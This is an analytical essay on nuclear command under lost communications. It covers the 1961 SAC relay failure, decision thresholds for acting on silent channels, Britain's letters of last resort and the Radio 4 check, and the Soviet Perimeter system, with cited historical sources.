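Fryklund wrote that the officers could think of two explanations, an attack or an equipment fault, and that both seemed unlikely. Intelligence had no reports of Soviet preparations and judged that the Soviet Union had only enough missiles and bombers to wound the United States and ensure its own destruction, so the prior probability of an attack was low. But SAC had duplicate circuits that were supposed to make it impossible for an ordinary fault to cut off the radars and Colorado Springs together, so losing contact with both was vastly more likely during an attack than without one.

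The likelihood ratio was wrong because the duplicate lines all ran through one point, where the trouble occurred. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of two lines is down for one minute in a thousand. If they fail independently, both will be down for one minute in a million. If they also pass through a relay station that is down for one minute in ten thousand, both will be down about a hundred times as often. Anyone who trusts a wiring diagram that shows the lines as separate will overestimate the strength of silence as evidence by about the same factor.

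The Air Force had deliberately kept the routes apart elsewhere. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, Ray's official study for Air Defense Command, describes two routes from the radar at Thule in Greenland. One went by undersea cable to Newfoundland and then overland through New York, Georgia and Texas. The other bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island and Labrador before joining commercial circuits, and it had become fully operational only ten weeks before the failure. Both routes ended at Colorado Springs, which passed the data on to Omaha, so keeping them separate could not protect SAC against a fault beyond that point.

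General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, picked up the red telephone to his bases without waiting for an explanation and ordered every bomber on alert to taxi to the runway and be ready to take off. The crews already had hydrogen bombs aboard and lists of targets. Contact came back slightly more than four minutes after it had failed, and the officers soon saw that nobody had attacked the radars or Colorado Springs. They let the bombers carry on to the runways to be safe, and half of SAC's bomber force was in position twelve and a half minutes after Power's first order.

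Later accounts disagree on some details. In *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War*, Phillips gives the date as 24 November and blames an overheated motor at a relay station in Colorado. He says he follows Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* where sources conflict. Chiles (2014), in *DEFCON Diaries*, blames a telephone technician's error at a microwave relay on Black Forest Road, near Colorado Springs, while the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung blames an AT&T switch. The single point of failure in Colorado is therefore well supported, but it is unclear what went wrong there. Phillips and the foundation also say SAC lost contact with three radar stations. Fryklund reported two, which must be correct because, according to Ray's history, the third station, at Fylingdales in England, did not start work until September 1963.

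Accounts differ on how SAC found the error. In Fryklund's, the lines simply came back. Phillips says that SAC radioed a B-52 bomber circling near Thule, whose crew contacted the radar station and reported that no attack had taken place. Chiles says that SAC used short-wave radio links. These accounts are compatible, since all of this could have happened within a few minutes. If Phillips is right, SAC settled the question through a channel that did not run through Colorado, and treated one message as stronger evidence than all the dead lines.

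The exact order the crews received is also unclear. A reader who said he had been a technician at Plattsburgh Air Force Base told Phillips that the order first arrived there as an "Alpha" alert, under which the bombers were to fly straight to their targets, and that a correction came before any took off. This is one man's recollection, and it conflicts with Fryklund, who wrote that even bombers already in the air would have turned back unless they received a further order. But Fryklund was probably giving the Pentagon's version, and officials there were anxious to show that the safeguards worked.

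### Common causes that are harder to remove

SAC rerouted its lines so that they no longer met at any point. A shared relay station is easy to fix because an engineer can find it on a map. But in May 1967 a solar storm disrupted SAC's communications and the BMEWS radars at the same time. The space physicist Delores Knipp told CBS News that SAC was putting more aircraft on ready-to-launch status while Air Force space weather officers were still trying to convince their superiors that the sun was to blame.

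The bomb alarm system was meant to help headquarters tell a broken line from a destroyed city when a site went silent. Sensors near American cities and bases showed green when all was well and yellow when they were out of contact. If a sensor detected the flash of a nuclear explosion, it was supposed to send a red signal before the blast destroyed it. But in the great power cut of November 1965, Phillips writes, circuit errors made two sensors show red when they should have shown yellow. Together, the red signals and the power cut looked like a blackout caused by nuclear explosions, and the government's emergency planning centre went on full alert.

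Thule had a bomb alarm and a direct radio link, and the Air Force kept a B-52 overhead to relay messages as an independent check. In January 1968 the B-52 caught fire, and the crew bailed out before they could tell SAC. The aircraft flew over the base and crashed seven miles away. The conventional explosive in its nuclear weapons went off without causing a nuclear explosion, though Phillips believes it could have caused one. If it had, this single accident would have turned the alarm red and cut both radio links, just as an attack would have.

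### When to act

A probability does not settle what a unit should do, because its two possible mistakes do not cost the same. Let p be the probability that war has begun, F the harm done by acting if there is peace (a false alarm), and M the harm done by holding back if there is war (a missed war). Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and holding back has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is to say when

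p > F / (F + M)

The probability threshold for concluding that war has begun is 50 per cent if a false alarm and a missed war are equally bad, and 99 per cent if a false alarm is 99 times worse. At the higher threshold, silence on one channel is far too little evidence, even in a crisis, and so is silence on two channels that share a receiver.

Each action has its own threshold, so the same evidence can justify one step and rule out another. Moving bombers to a runway does little harm if there is no war, and could save them if there is. If missing a war would be a thousand times worse than taxiing for nothing, the threshold is a probability of war of about 0.1 per cent, and one silent channel is enough to pass it on an ordinary day. Power was wrong about the lines, but moving the bombers may still have been right. Sending them to bomb their targets would have required far better evidence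 than he had.

But alerts carry a risk, which F should include. Phillips describes how they could reinforce each other when the other side sees the preparations and responds, and its response seems to confirm the original false alarm.

M is also easy to overstate. It covers only what the unit's own action could still achieve, not the damage the enemy has already done. A submarine cannot restore a destroyed country by firing back. Retaliation deters only if the enemy expects it beforehand, and by the time a crew has to decide, deterrence has already failed. A government writing orders in peacetime can reasonably count the deterrent value of promising to retaliate, which lowers the threshold, but a captain who asks only what firing would now achieve might set it much higher.

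### Whether to wait

Besides acting or doing nothing, a unit can often wait and find out more. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* examines this choice for an intelligence analyst, who can warn a leader at once or wait until the situation is clearer. The best choice depends partly on how fast the crisis is moving.

A hidden submarine loses little by waiting, since its missiles will probably be just as usable tomorrow. The crew in the crisis example, which puts the probability of war at 48 per cent, can raise an antenna and search for ordinary civilian radio, a check that British captains reportedly make. If the chance of finding normal programmes is 0.9 in peace and 0.01 in war, finding them lowers the probability of war to 1 per cent, and not finding them raises it to 90 per cent. The search would reduce the crew's chance of choosing wrongly from about half to about 6 per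 cent. If acting in peace and failing to act in war are assumed to be equally bad, the search is worth making unless the delay would lose roughly nine-tenths of what acting could achieve in a real war. If the crew's threshold for acting is 99 per cent, it should keep looking even after a failed search.

A second day of silence is much weaker evidence than the first. A broken receiver stays broken, so the two days are not independent. If half of all peacetime silences last into a second day, while a destroyed transmitter stays silent, the second day only doubles the odds. On an ordinary day, that raises the crew's estimate from 0.9 per cent to 1.8 per cent. A crew that multiplied the odds by 90 again would get 45 per cent, making the same mistake as a crew that treated two channels on one receiver as independent.

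SAC had far less time. Ray puts the expected warning from BMEWS at 15 to 37 minutes, so the four minutes without contact in 1961 could have used up more than a quarter of it. Bombers helped because, unlike ballistic missiles, they could take off before the decision to attack was final and wait in the air for a second order. Fryklund wrote that if Power had sent them up, SAC and the civilian leadership would have had at least two hours to check before sending a final order to attack.

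Even so, a few minutes can be enough if the right check is available. On 9 November 1979 an exercise tape running on a warning computer made displays at four American command centres show a full-scale Soviet attack. Phillips reports that NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, contacted its radars and learned that neither they nor the satellites had detected any missiles. The conference assessing the threat ended after six minutes. False alerts in June 1980 also ended quickly. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* says the military suspended its alert actions because the warning systems showed nothing unusual. If a radar is known to be working and reports no missiles, that is strong evidence of peace, with a likelihood ratio well below one.

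A unit that believes it is under attack may think it has no time to check anything, as the captain of B-59 perhaps did. If waiting really would mean losing the weapon, then waiting has no value, and the unit must choose between acting and doing nothing. But the threshold for acting is still F / (F + M). Having less time makes it harder to get better evidence, but doesn't strengthen the evidence the unit already has. The belief that there is no time may rest on the same doubtful signs as the belief that there is a war.

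### Using numbers that nobody has

One objection is that nobody knows the prior. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, observe that scholars have given little attention to the probability of nuclear war, and they need 14 interrelated scenarios to model how one might start. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* uses data on past wars and finds that a power law, a common way to model war deaths, cannot serve as a prior without an upper bound, and that other distributions fit better. But these distributions describe how deadly wars become, so they are of little help to a captain who wants to know whether one has begun.

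In *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck treat probability as a degree of belief, so their method does not need a long record of nuclear wars. A crew's belief can still be badly wrong, though. A prior of 1 in 10,000 for a single day, if applied every day, implies about a 3.6 per cent chance of war each year. Anyone who finds that too high for peacetime would need a lower prior.

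It is better to work backwards and calculate the prior that would justify acting. If a crew must be 99 per cent sure of war before acting, and has two silent channels that share a receiver, it would need to have thought war 38 per cent likely before the silence began. With one silent channel, it would need 52 per cent. The prior on an ordinary day is far below both figures, even if its exact value is unknown. With two independent channels, a prior of 1.2 per cent would be enough. In this example, whether the channels are independent matters far more than whether the prior is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000.

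In peacetime, a navy can record how often its channels fail, and especially how often they fail together. It cannot measure how likely silence would be in war, but an error in that estimate may matter less. If silence has a probability of 0.9 in war and 0.01 in peace, the likelihood ratio is 90. Raising the wartime probability to 1 increases the ratio only to 100, whereas finding that peacetime silences are ten times as common as expected cuts it to 9.

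A crisis makes those peacetime records less reliable. It makes war more likely, but it also makes innocent failures more common by straining equipment and people. Phillips gives examples from the Cuban missile crisis. The Air Force rushed unfinished radar stations into service, so the planned overlap between them was not always available. On 28 October 1962, operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile heading for Florida after a test tape and a passing satellite confused them. The office that normally warned them about satellites had been given other work during the crisis, and the radars that might have contradicted them were not running. Later that day, a station at Laredo, Texas, which had just begun operating, mistook another satellite for two missiles.

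Sabotage can also cut communications in peacetime, so even a silence with a hostile cause doesn't prove that war has begun. In May 1961 radicals dynamited three microwave towers in the western United States and interrupted SAC's alert network. According to Chiles, this briefly raised fears of a Soviet attack, because most analysts expected one to begin with sabotage.

If a crisis made innocent silences ten times as common, the likelihood ratio for one silent channel would drop from 90 to 9, and a crisis prior of 1 in 100 would rise to about 8 per cent instead of 48. That is still roughly nine times the figure for the same silence on an ordinary day, so a crew would be right to worry more in a crisis. But it would worry far too much if it raised its prior for the crisis and kept using the failure rate from a quiet year.

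## British letters of last resort: orders written before the war

The British government has tried to settle in advance what a submarine captain should do if nobody is left to give him orders. Soon after taking office, each prime minister writes four identical letters of instruction by hand, one for the captain of each British missile submarine. At least one such submarine has been on patrol at all times since 1969. A captain may open his letter only if he concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the government that would normally command him. No captain has ever opened one, according to Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026).

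### From Downing Street to the safe

A new prime minister first receives a briefing, though accounts differ on who gives it. According to John Gower's *United Kingdom* (2019), Cabinet Office staff explain the options. Gower, a retired rear admiral, worked on nuclear command at the Ministry of Defence until 2014 and included only what was already public. Il Post instead says that the Chief of the Defence Staff and several admirals bring draft letters, along with a shredder for any notes and drafts the prime minister does not use.

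The prime minister may receive two briefings, one on the weapons and one on the letters. Lord Guthrie, Chief of the Defence Staff in 1997, remembered that Tony Blair "went quite quiet" when told what the missiles could do (Forces News, *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse*). The Cabinet Office is responsible for the letters, as the Ministry of Defence confirmed in July 2026 in reply to a freedom of information request from Pashby (2026, *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*).

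The prime minister can adapt one of the drafts or start from a blank page. Each sealed letter goes into a safe inside another safe aboard a submarine. In *Information regarding how the handwritten sealed letters by the new Prime Minister* (2019), the Ministry of Defence refused to explain how a letter reaches a submarine already at sea, saying the answer would interest potential adversaries. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the old letters unopened. The Ministry of Defence and the Cabinet Office have both said they hold no past letters, so historians will probably never read one.

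The letters now in force are probably Andy Burnham's. He replaced Keir Starmer in July 2026, and Il Post reported on 20 July that writing them would be one of his first tasks. The Prime Minister's Office's *Burnham drives defence to deliver security and growth in every postcode* (2026) shows him in office ten days later. It is not public whether all four submarines have his letters yet. The Ministry of Defence says it keeps each letter until a later version replaces it, so a submarine on patrol during the handover may have kept Starmer's.

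### What a captain checks first

The best official evidence about the checks is a brief that officials wrote in case Margaret Thatcher lost the general election of June 1983. *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024), from the defence blog Thin Pinstriped Line, quotes it at length. At the time, each British submarine armed with Polaris missiles, the predecessor of today's Trident, carried two sealed envelopes. The captain was to open the first if there were indications of a nuclear attack on the United Kingdom, or if all Polaris and other naval broadcasts had been silent for four hours. It contained instructions from the Commander-in-Chief Fleet, the admiral in charge of the navy's ships, on when the captain could open the second envelope, which held the prime minister's letter.

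Four hours is not long, but weak evidence was enough for opening the first envelope because doing so in peacetime would have done almost no harm. The admiral presumably required much stronger evidence for opening the second. The brief does not repeat his conditions, and The National Archives' *Arrangements for briefing a new Prime Minister* records that a companion file of draft briefs from the same election is still closed. Sealing the conditions may have made it harder for an enemy to learn them and fake the signs.

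Accounts of the Trident submarines mention no letter from the admiral. Gower describes only a "most complex and exhaustive process" with many stages that takes considerable time. According to The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews*, the crew listens in several ways for transmissions from different levels of the Royal Navy and the Ministry of Defence, and then for new episodes of *Today*, the morning news programme on BBC Radio 4. New episodes would matter because a recording could go on playing after everyone at the station was dead.

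The best-known part of the procedure is the Radio 4 check, and its earliest source seems to be the historian Peter Hennessy. *World ends when you can't hear Naughtie* (Bevins, September 1996) quoted Hennessy's preface to a new book, *Muddling Through*. Hennessy wrote that he had been "tickled (in a grim way)" to learn that a captain's final check would be to tune in to *Today*. If the programme was missing for "a highly secret number of days", the captain would open his orders. Hennessy did not say who had told him. In his later book *The Secret State*, he described *Today* as only "one of the very last tests". James Acton, a physicist who works on nuclear policy, reproduces that passage in Arms Control Wonk's *MAD nukes and Englishmen* (2007).

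Later versions are more precise but no better supported. New Atlas' *The long goodbye* (2026) replaces the secret number of days with 48 hours but cites no source. Forces News mentions reports that submarines briefly went on nuclear alert in 2004 when a power cut took Radio 4 off the air for fifteen minutes, which is hard to reconcile with any version in which a captain waits for hours or days. Baker's *How a 60-year-old BBC radio show may be one of the only* repeats the basic story.

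Hackaday's *Radio Apocalypse* (2023) describes the idea as a popular rumour that is probably untrue. But the naval historian James Jinks says it is real, according to an Economist report relayed in HotNews.ro's *BBC își închide cel mai vechi serviciu, după aproape un secol*. Jinks co-wrote a history of the submarine service with Hennessy, so the two may be relying on the same people.

The existence of the letters and the four-hour rule of the Polaris era are official. The evidence for the Radio 4 check is second-hand testimony from a historian with unusually good access to officials, and other accounts mostly repeat it. A modest version of the claim is quite likely true, since any crew looking for signs of life at home would try the BBC. The evidence for a rule with a fixed number of days is much weaker.

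For this check, the crew would also have needed an antenna at or very near the surface. By the skin-depth formula given earlier, Radio 4's 198-kilohertz long-wave signal would lose almost two-thirds of its strength with every 56 centimetres of seawater. The crew would also have had to be within range of the transmitter. Silence would have been meaningful only if they had been able to hear the station the day before.

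The BBC closed its long-wave service at the end of June 2026, after more than ninety years of broadcasts from Droitwich. RadioToday's *Long wave ends but mast campaign begins* (2026) reports that the service ended with the shipping forecast and the national anthem. The Irish Times' *BBC shuts down long wave radio service after almost a century* (2026) attributes the closure to ageing technology. Radio 4 continues on other frequencies and online, so silence at 198 kilohertz is no longer a sign of war. A crew that had missed the news of the closure would have found one of its checks failing in peacetime. Il Post says that the submarines' new protocols replace listening to the radio with more modern means, including satellite signals. It gives no source for this, and the protocols are secret.

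### Three ways to hear nothing

The prime minister's letter tells the captain what to do once the government is gone, but he must judge for himself whether it is gone, which may be harder. He must make that judgement without knowing what the prime minister wrote. Opening the letter by mistake would do little damage if the order is to hold fire but could kill millions of people if it is to retaliate, so he has to be as careful as if he knew the order was to retaliate.

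The prime minister's death alone would not bring the letters into use. Gower says that in a crisis the prime minister may appoint deputies who can take over the decision. In the plans of the 1980s, one deputy would have stayed in Whitehall while another went to the fleet headquarters at Northwood, on the edge of London. Ministers could also send small groups of colleagues and officials out of the capital, each able to act as a government if London was destroyed. The most senior surviving minister would then have taken control of the Polaris submarines. The 1983 brief reserved the letters for a situation in which "all organised government was destroyed".

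Here is what a captain might find in three cases that begin with the same loss of naval broadcasts.

| What has happened | British civilian radio | Foreign radio | Is the condition for opening met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack has destroyed Britain and its government | Silent | News of a nuclear war, or silence | Yes |
| The naval transmitters have failed | Normal | Normal | No |
| The government is alive but cannot broadcast | Silent | News of an attack | No |

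If Britain has been destroyed, the procedure should work roughly as intended. The broadcasts stop and do not return, and the captain can learn why from other stations, if any survive. However, the captain still has to work out who attacked, because a letter written in peacetime cannot identify the enemy and London would be silent whoever was responsible. A captain who has orders to retaliate but does not know who attacked should not fire at the country that seems most likely.

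Failed transmitters are the easiest case if the submarine's own receivers work. After four hours, a Polaris captain would have opened the admiral's envelope, found the BBC on the air and presumably stopped there. Gower says the modern system has several transmission paths on different frequencies and no single point of failure. If so, they should very rarely all fail without an attack, so losing all of them would be more alarming. Officers at Strategic Air Command wrongly made the same inference about their duplicate lines in 1961.

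A fault in the submarine's antenna would block signals from the navy, the BBC and every foreign station at once, so a captain who can't hear anything on any frequency should first suspect his own equipment. If he can pick up ordinary programmes from Ireland or Norway, he has good evidence that his receiver works and that there has been no nuclear war.

The last and most dangerous case is a limited attack that wrecks the transmitters and blacks out much of the country while the prime minister is alive in a bunker, trying to arrange a ceasefire. From the submarine, this looks almost exactly like the destruction of Britain, because there has been a real attack and both the navy and the BBC are silent. If the captain opens the letter and finds an order to retaliate, he may carry out a decision that the prime minister has since reversed, and restart a war that was about to end.

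Waiting is the best way to tell a destroyed government from one that has only lost communications. A surviving government will eventually repair a transmitter or ask an ally to pass on a message, so a long silence suggests that the government is gone. A hidden submarine can wait, and the British system allows time for this. Gower says that in peacetime the missiles have no targets set and need several days' notice to fire. But the prime minister can shorten that notice in a crisis, and a badly damaged government may need weeks to get a message out. None of the published accounts gives a length of time that a captain should wait.

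### What the prime minister can write

Most accounts give the prime minister four options: order the captain to retaliate, order him not to, leave the decision to him, or place the submarine under an ally's command. Il Post names the United States and Canada as the possible allies. The evidence for the four options is thin. Hennessy got a version of the list from an unnamed "veteran nuclear planner", whom Arms Control Wonk quotes. In the planner's version, the captain could join the Americans, sail to Australia, attack Moscow or use his own judgement. It included no explicit order not to retaliate, although sailing to Australia might amount to the same thing.

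When Pashby asked the Ministry of Defence for any document showing these options, it found none and suggested asking the Cabinet Office. The list could still be right, since the Cabinet Office runs the process. Either way, a prime minister can write a letter from scratch and so is not limited to four choices.

Only a few people who might have had to decide have said what they would have done. Denis Healey, defence secretary in the 1960s, told Hennessy for a BBC programme that he would have found it very hard to agree to using a nuclear weapon, because most of the people killed would be innocent civilians. Acton (2008) reports that Healey would have decided against retaliation. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, said that if nuclear weapons became necessary, the deterrent would already have failed, but that if he had felt it necessary to use them, "then I would have done it".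 In an earlier interview, which Bevins quotes, Callaghan said he would have had great difficulty making the decision.

Forces News also claims, without naming a programme or date, that Gordon Brown, Tony Blair and John Major told the BBC they had ruled out using nuclear weapons against civilian targets. The claim fits badly with the secrecy of the letters and with Gower's statement that only the sitting prime minister knows what they contain, so it would be unwise to rely on it. David Cameron has said only that he asked Major how he had approached the task.

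Arms Control Wonk reports that senior naval officers who knew the procedure thought a captain might well use his own judgement even if the prime minister's letter ordered him to retaliate.

### Whether to retaliate after deterrence has failed

Healey's position follows from the earlier point that deterrence has already failed by the time a crew has to decide. Firing would then only kill huge numbers of people who had no part in the decision to attack, so the captain should hold his fire. But if an enemy is confident that every British leader will reason this way, the threat no longer deters and an attack becomes more likely.

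The American philosopher Gregory Kavka gave the problem its classic form in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). He imagined someone who can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by intending to retaliate against innocent people, but who would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate if the attack came anyway. Kavka drew three uncomfortable conclusions:

1. It can be right to form the intention to do something that it would be wrong to do.
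2. A rational and good person may be unable to form that intention, because they know they would have no good reason to act on it.
3. It could therefore be right for such a person to try to corrupt themselves, and become someone who really would retaliate.

The letters divide Kavka's problem between two people. The prime minister need not worry about losing the will to retaliate after an attack, because by then the prime minister will be dead and unable to change the order. Kavka's defence of deterrence depends on a gap between intending to retaliate and doing it. A prime minister who writes "retaliate" cannot use that gap as an excuse, because the order has already been given and there will be no chance to reconsider it once the attack comes. The captain must decide whether to carry out the order, even though retaliating may no longer do any good.

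Secrecy changes the problem even more. Kavka's example assumes that only a real intention to retaliate will deter the enemy. But Gower argues that the letters deter whatever is in them, because an enemy can never rule out an order to retaliate. Let G be what an enemy would gain by destroying Britain, L what it would lose in a British retaliation, and q the probability it gives to that retaliation. It has reason not to attack if

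q × L > G

If an enemy would lose fifty times as much from retaliation as it would gain from attacking, any chance of retaliation above 2 per cent is enough to deter it. The enemy will never see the letter, so what a particular prime minister writes cannot affect its estimate of that chance. On this argument, a prime minister can order the captain not to retaliate without weakening deterrence.

An enemy can follow the same reasoning without seeing the letter, and conclude that every sensible prime minister writes "do not retaliate". This would probably lower q, but not close to zero. Healey and Callaghan gave different answers to much the same question, so an enemy could hardly be sure what another prime minister had written, and the captain might retaliate on his own judgement.

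In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez reject Kavka's first conclusion. They hold that it is wrong to intend to kill innocent people even conditionally, however much good the intention does, and that nuclear deterrence is therefore wrong. A prime minister who secretly orders the captain to hold fire does not fully escape this objection, because the crew still has to train for an attack and be willing to carry it out.

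David Gauthier reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). He argued that if it was rational to adopt a policy of retaliation because it made an attack less likely, then it is rational to carry it out when the attack comes. This is hard to accept from the captain's position, since he would be killing millions of people under a policy that had already failed to prevent the attack. The argument is also weaker for a secret letter than for a public threat, because a policy can only deter an enemy who can detect it, and nobody can detect what is in a sealed envelope.

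David Lewis's reply, in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), fits the British letters best. Lewis thought that in practice a country's nuclear weapons deter by existing, whatever its leaders privately intend. If he was right, a prime minister does not need to form the terrible intention that Kavka described.

Retaliation could still save lives if the enemy were still attacking Britain's allies and the strike hit the enemy's forces. A prime minister writing in peacetime cannot know whether that will be so, which is a reason to leave the decision to the captain or, better, to an ally whose leaders are alive and know how the war is going. But the ally would have its own interests, and the captain would have to contact it safely.

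### Crews that can fire without a code

A British captain who finds an order to retaliate can carry it out with what is on board. Gower explains that because of the last resort policy, the British system has no permissive action links, which are locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. Each submarine also carries all the information needed to launch against a wide range of potential enemies, so the safeguard against an unauthorised launch is the crew.

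The Royal Navy opposed such locks in the 1960s. According to documents that the BBC's *Newsnight* reported in 2007, the government's scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, wanted them on British weapons, but the Navy objected to the suggestion that senior officers might disobey clear orders. The Navy's argument is weak because a lock also protects against an officer who is loyal but mistaken, as Savitsky would have been if he had fired B-59's nuclear torpedo.

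Unlike Britain, the United States moved toward putting coded locks on its nuclear weapons, though more slowly at sea than on land. In June 1962 John F. Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries, in a now-declassified memorandum. Weinstein's account shows that American submarines remained an exception for decades. The Pentagon's 1994 Nuclear Posture Review called for locks or an equivalent on every nuclear system, including submarines, by 1997. A crew that needs a code from outside cannot fire if everyone who could send it is dead, even if the captain is certain that his country has been destroyed.

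The American approach depends on keeping someone alive who can give a valid order. Eisenhower's pre-delegations, since declassified, did this by giving authority to senior commanders, who could pass orders down to many units. The British letters give the order directly to the submarine captain. Eisenhower's instructions could apply while the president was alive and well, whereas a British captain has to conclude that there is no government left. So Eisenhower's commanders were more likely to act too early in a fast-moving crisis, while the main risk with the letters is that a captain who has lost contact with the government wrongly concludes that it has been destroyed.

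Britain had a closer equivalent to Eisenhower's arrangement for its bombers. According to the 1983 brief in Thin Pinstriped Line, the head of RAF Strike Command had standing authority to order nuclear retaliation if nuclear weapons had exploded in Britain and he could not get a political decision. The bombers could survive only by taking off, and then they would soon run out of fuel. Officials saw no need to give the fleet commander the same power, because the submarines could survive an attack and wait for orders.

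### How much the letters matter

The blog Thin Pinstriped Line argues that the letters matter far less than their fame suggests. A captain would need his letter only if an attack had killed the prime minister, both deputies and every dispersed group of ministers, or left none of them able to send a message. The blog considers this practically impossible. To achieve it by surprise, the Soviet Union would have had to prepare for a full nuclear war without Western intelligence noticing, and it would still have faced retaliation from whatever forces survived. British intelligence judged a surprise attack unlikely as early as the 1960s.

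This is a good reason to doubt that anyone would open a letter, but "practically impossible" is too strong. The deputies were to take up their posts only as tension rose, so an attack without warning could have caught all of them in London. The fleet headquarters was close enough to London to be destroyed in the same attack. Even by the blog's account, a surprise attack in peacetime would have left no dispersed group of ministers able to send the submarines an order.

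In the 1983 brief, officials gave a narrower reason for keeping the letters. They admitted that it was hard to plan for the destruction of the whole government, but feared that the deterrent would not be credible in all circumstances if the Russians found out there was no plan. This reasoning depends on what the enemy knows, yet Gower says the government made the procedure formally public only in 2008, some forty years after it began. Until then, the letters could have deterred only an enemy who had guessed they existed or had learned of them from spies or from writers such as Hennessy.

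## The Soviet Perimeter system: loss of contact as a condition for launch

Soviet engineers built Perimeter to get a launch order to the country's land-based missiles after its leaders were dead. The Soviet Union kept most of its long-range warheads on land, many of them in silos whose positions the Americans knew, so anyone who survived an attack on Moscow might have had only minutes to retaliate. A British missile submarine captain can take days to decide whether his government still exists, because the enemy does not know where he is. Perimeter consisted of sensors, bunker crews and rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. Western writers also call it the Dead Hand, though some people reserve that name for a fully automatic version.

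### An attack faster than an order

Soviet leaders had little time to respond even if the missiles came from the United States. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, described the timetable in a December 1992 interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), a Pentagon study by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull. Satellites detected a launch about 30 minutes before impact, but officers did not treat the attack as confirmed until radar picked up the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first one landed. Sending the order to retaliate took 13 seconds and firing the Soviet missiles another 60, so if the leaders took ten minutes to decide after the radar confirmation, they had less than three minutes to spare.

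American Pershing II missiles, which began to arrive in West Germany in late 1983, threatened to remove that margin. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* gives their flight time to Moscow as six minutes, although their US-declared range fell short of the city. It is a student article that relies heavily on David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*. Vitalii Kataev, a Central Committee defence official who took part in Korobushin's interview, said the missiles' only possible target was the leadership in Moscow.

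Soviet leaders would also have struggled to decide quickly. During a 1972 exercise, Leonid Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button and wanted to know whether it was "definitely an exercise", according to a general's recollection in Burr and Savranskaya's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). Konstantin Chernenko, who led the country in 1984, was in hospital for most of his time in office, according to Beudot.

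*Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) describes three briefcases that transmit permission to launch, one each for the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, and says that missile command posts need a code from at least two. FAS's *Strategic Command and Control*, which describes the late 1990s, says instead that the General Staff holds the codes and can launch with or without political permission. In either case, a successful strike on a handful of command posts around Moscow could have left thousands of working warheads with nobody able to authorise their launch.

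The American solution was pre-delegation, which meant authorizing commanders in advance to launch nuclear weapons. Blair (2014) writes that Soviet leaders abhorred this idea because they were used to controlling everything from the top. Perimeter let them put off handing over launch authority until they thought war was close.

### Dates and the test of November 1984

Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, made Perimeter public in a newspaper article. His *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) dates the design to the 1970s. Goldmanis's *The Soviet Nuclear Defense System* (2015) and Beudot both say development began in 1974, but both take this from Hoffman. Korobushin said that in 1977 the Soviets had developed a system for ordering launches. He may have meant only the rockets that broadcast the orders, which are useful with or without automatic sensors.

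The best-documented event is a test on 13 November 1984. According to Blair, the General Staff started it by sending a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station passed a launch order to a rocket at Kapustin Yar, near the Volga. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to an SS-18 intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, and saw nothing unusual in them. Goldmanis says that Soviet officials delayed the second missile because they thought American satellites were watching, which might explain the gap. However, his article gets several other details wrong, such as who led the country in 1984.

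The test showed that a rocket could carry an order to a distant missile. It was much weaker evidence for the rest of the system, because no real explosion set off the sensors and everyone taking part knew the leadership was alive.

Hoffman writes that Perimeter entered service in 1985, in an obituary of one of its developers printed in West Hawaii Today. Ryabikhin gives 1986, citing the Russian defence ministry's website. The first date could be the start of duty and the second formal acceptance a few months later, but neither Hoffman nor Ryabikhin explains the difference.

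### The reported sequence

The General Staff first had to switch Perimeter on. Blair describes a "fail deadly" message containing part of the missiles' unlock codes, without which the radio station could not launch them. A faulty sensor in peacetime therefore should not have caused a launch. Asked in an interview whether an earthquake could trigger the system, Korobushin replied that it was "not on" and that the military would activate it only in a crisis.

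This made Perimeter useless against an attack that came without warning, unless the General Staff had time to send the message. The General Staff could also switch the system on too readily. Kataev said that his department regarded the early 1980s as "a pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night. If the General Staff had taken the same view, it could have left Perimeter switched on for years, without the first safeguard.

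Next, the system used sensors to check for nuclear explosions. The accounts mention light, radioactivity, ground shock and a jump in air pressure. These sensors would have been a better guide to war than early-warning radar, because they detected explosions rather than blips that might be missiles. A system that required several of these effects together should have ignored earthquakes, which shake the ground without a flash, and reactor accidents like Chernobyl, which release radiation without a nuclear blast wave. But the sensors could not show who had set off a bomb, or why. If they missed an attack, the bunker crew would have had no authority to launch.

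The third step was to check the links to the General Staff. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), a magazine article based largely on interviews with Soviet veterans, says that the system would shut down and leave the decision to the survivors if the links still worked and there was no further sign of attack for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour. Working links could therefore have prevented retaliation even if the officers at the General Staff were dead. It was far more dangerous for the links to fail while the General Staff was unharmed, because that could have led to a launch the leaders had not ordered.

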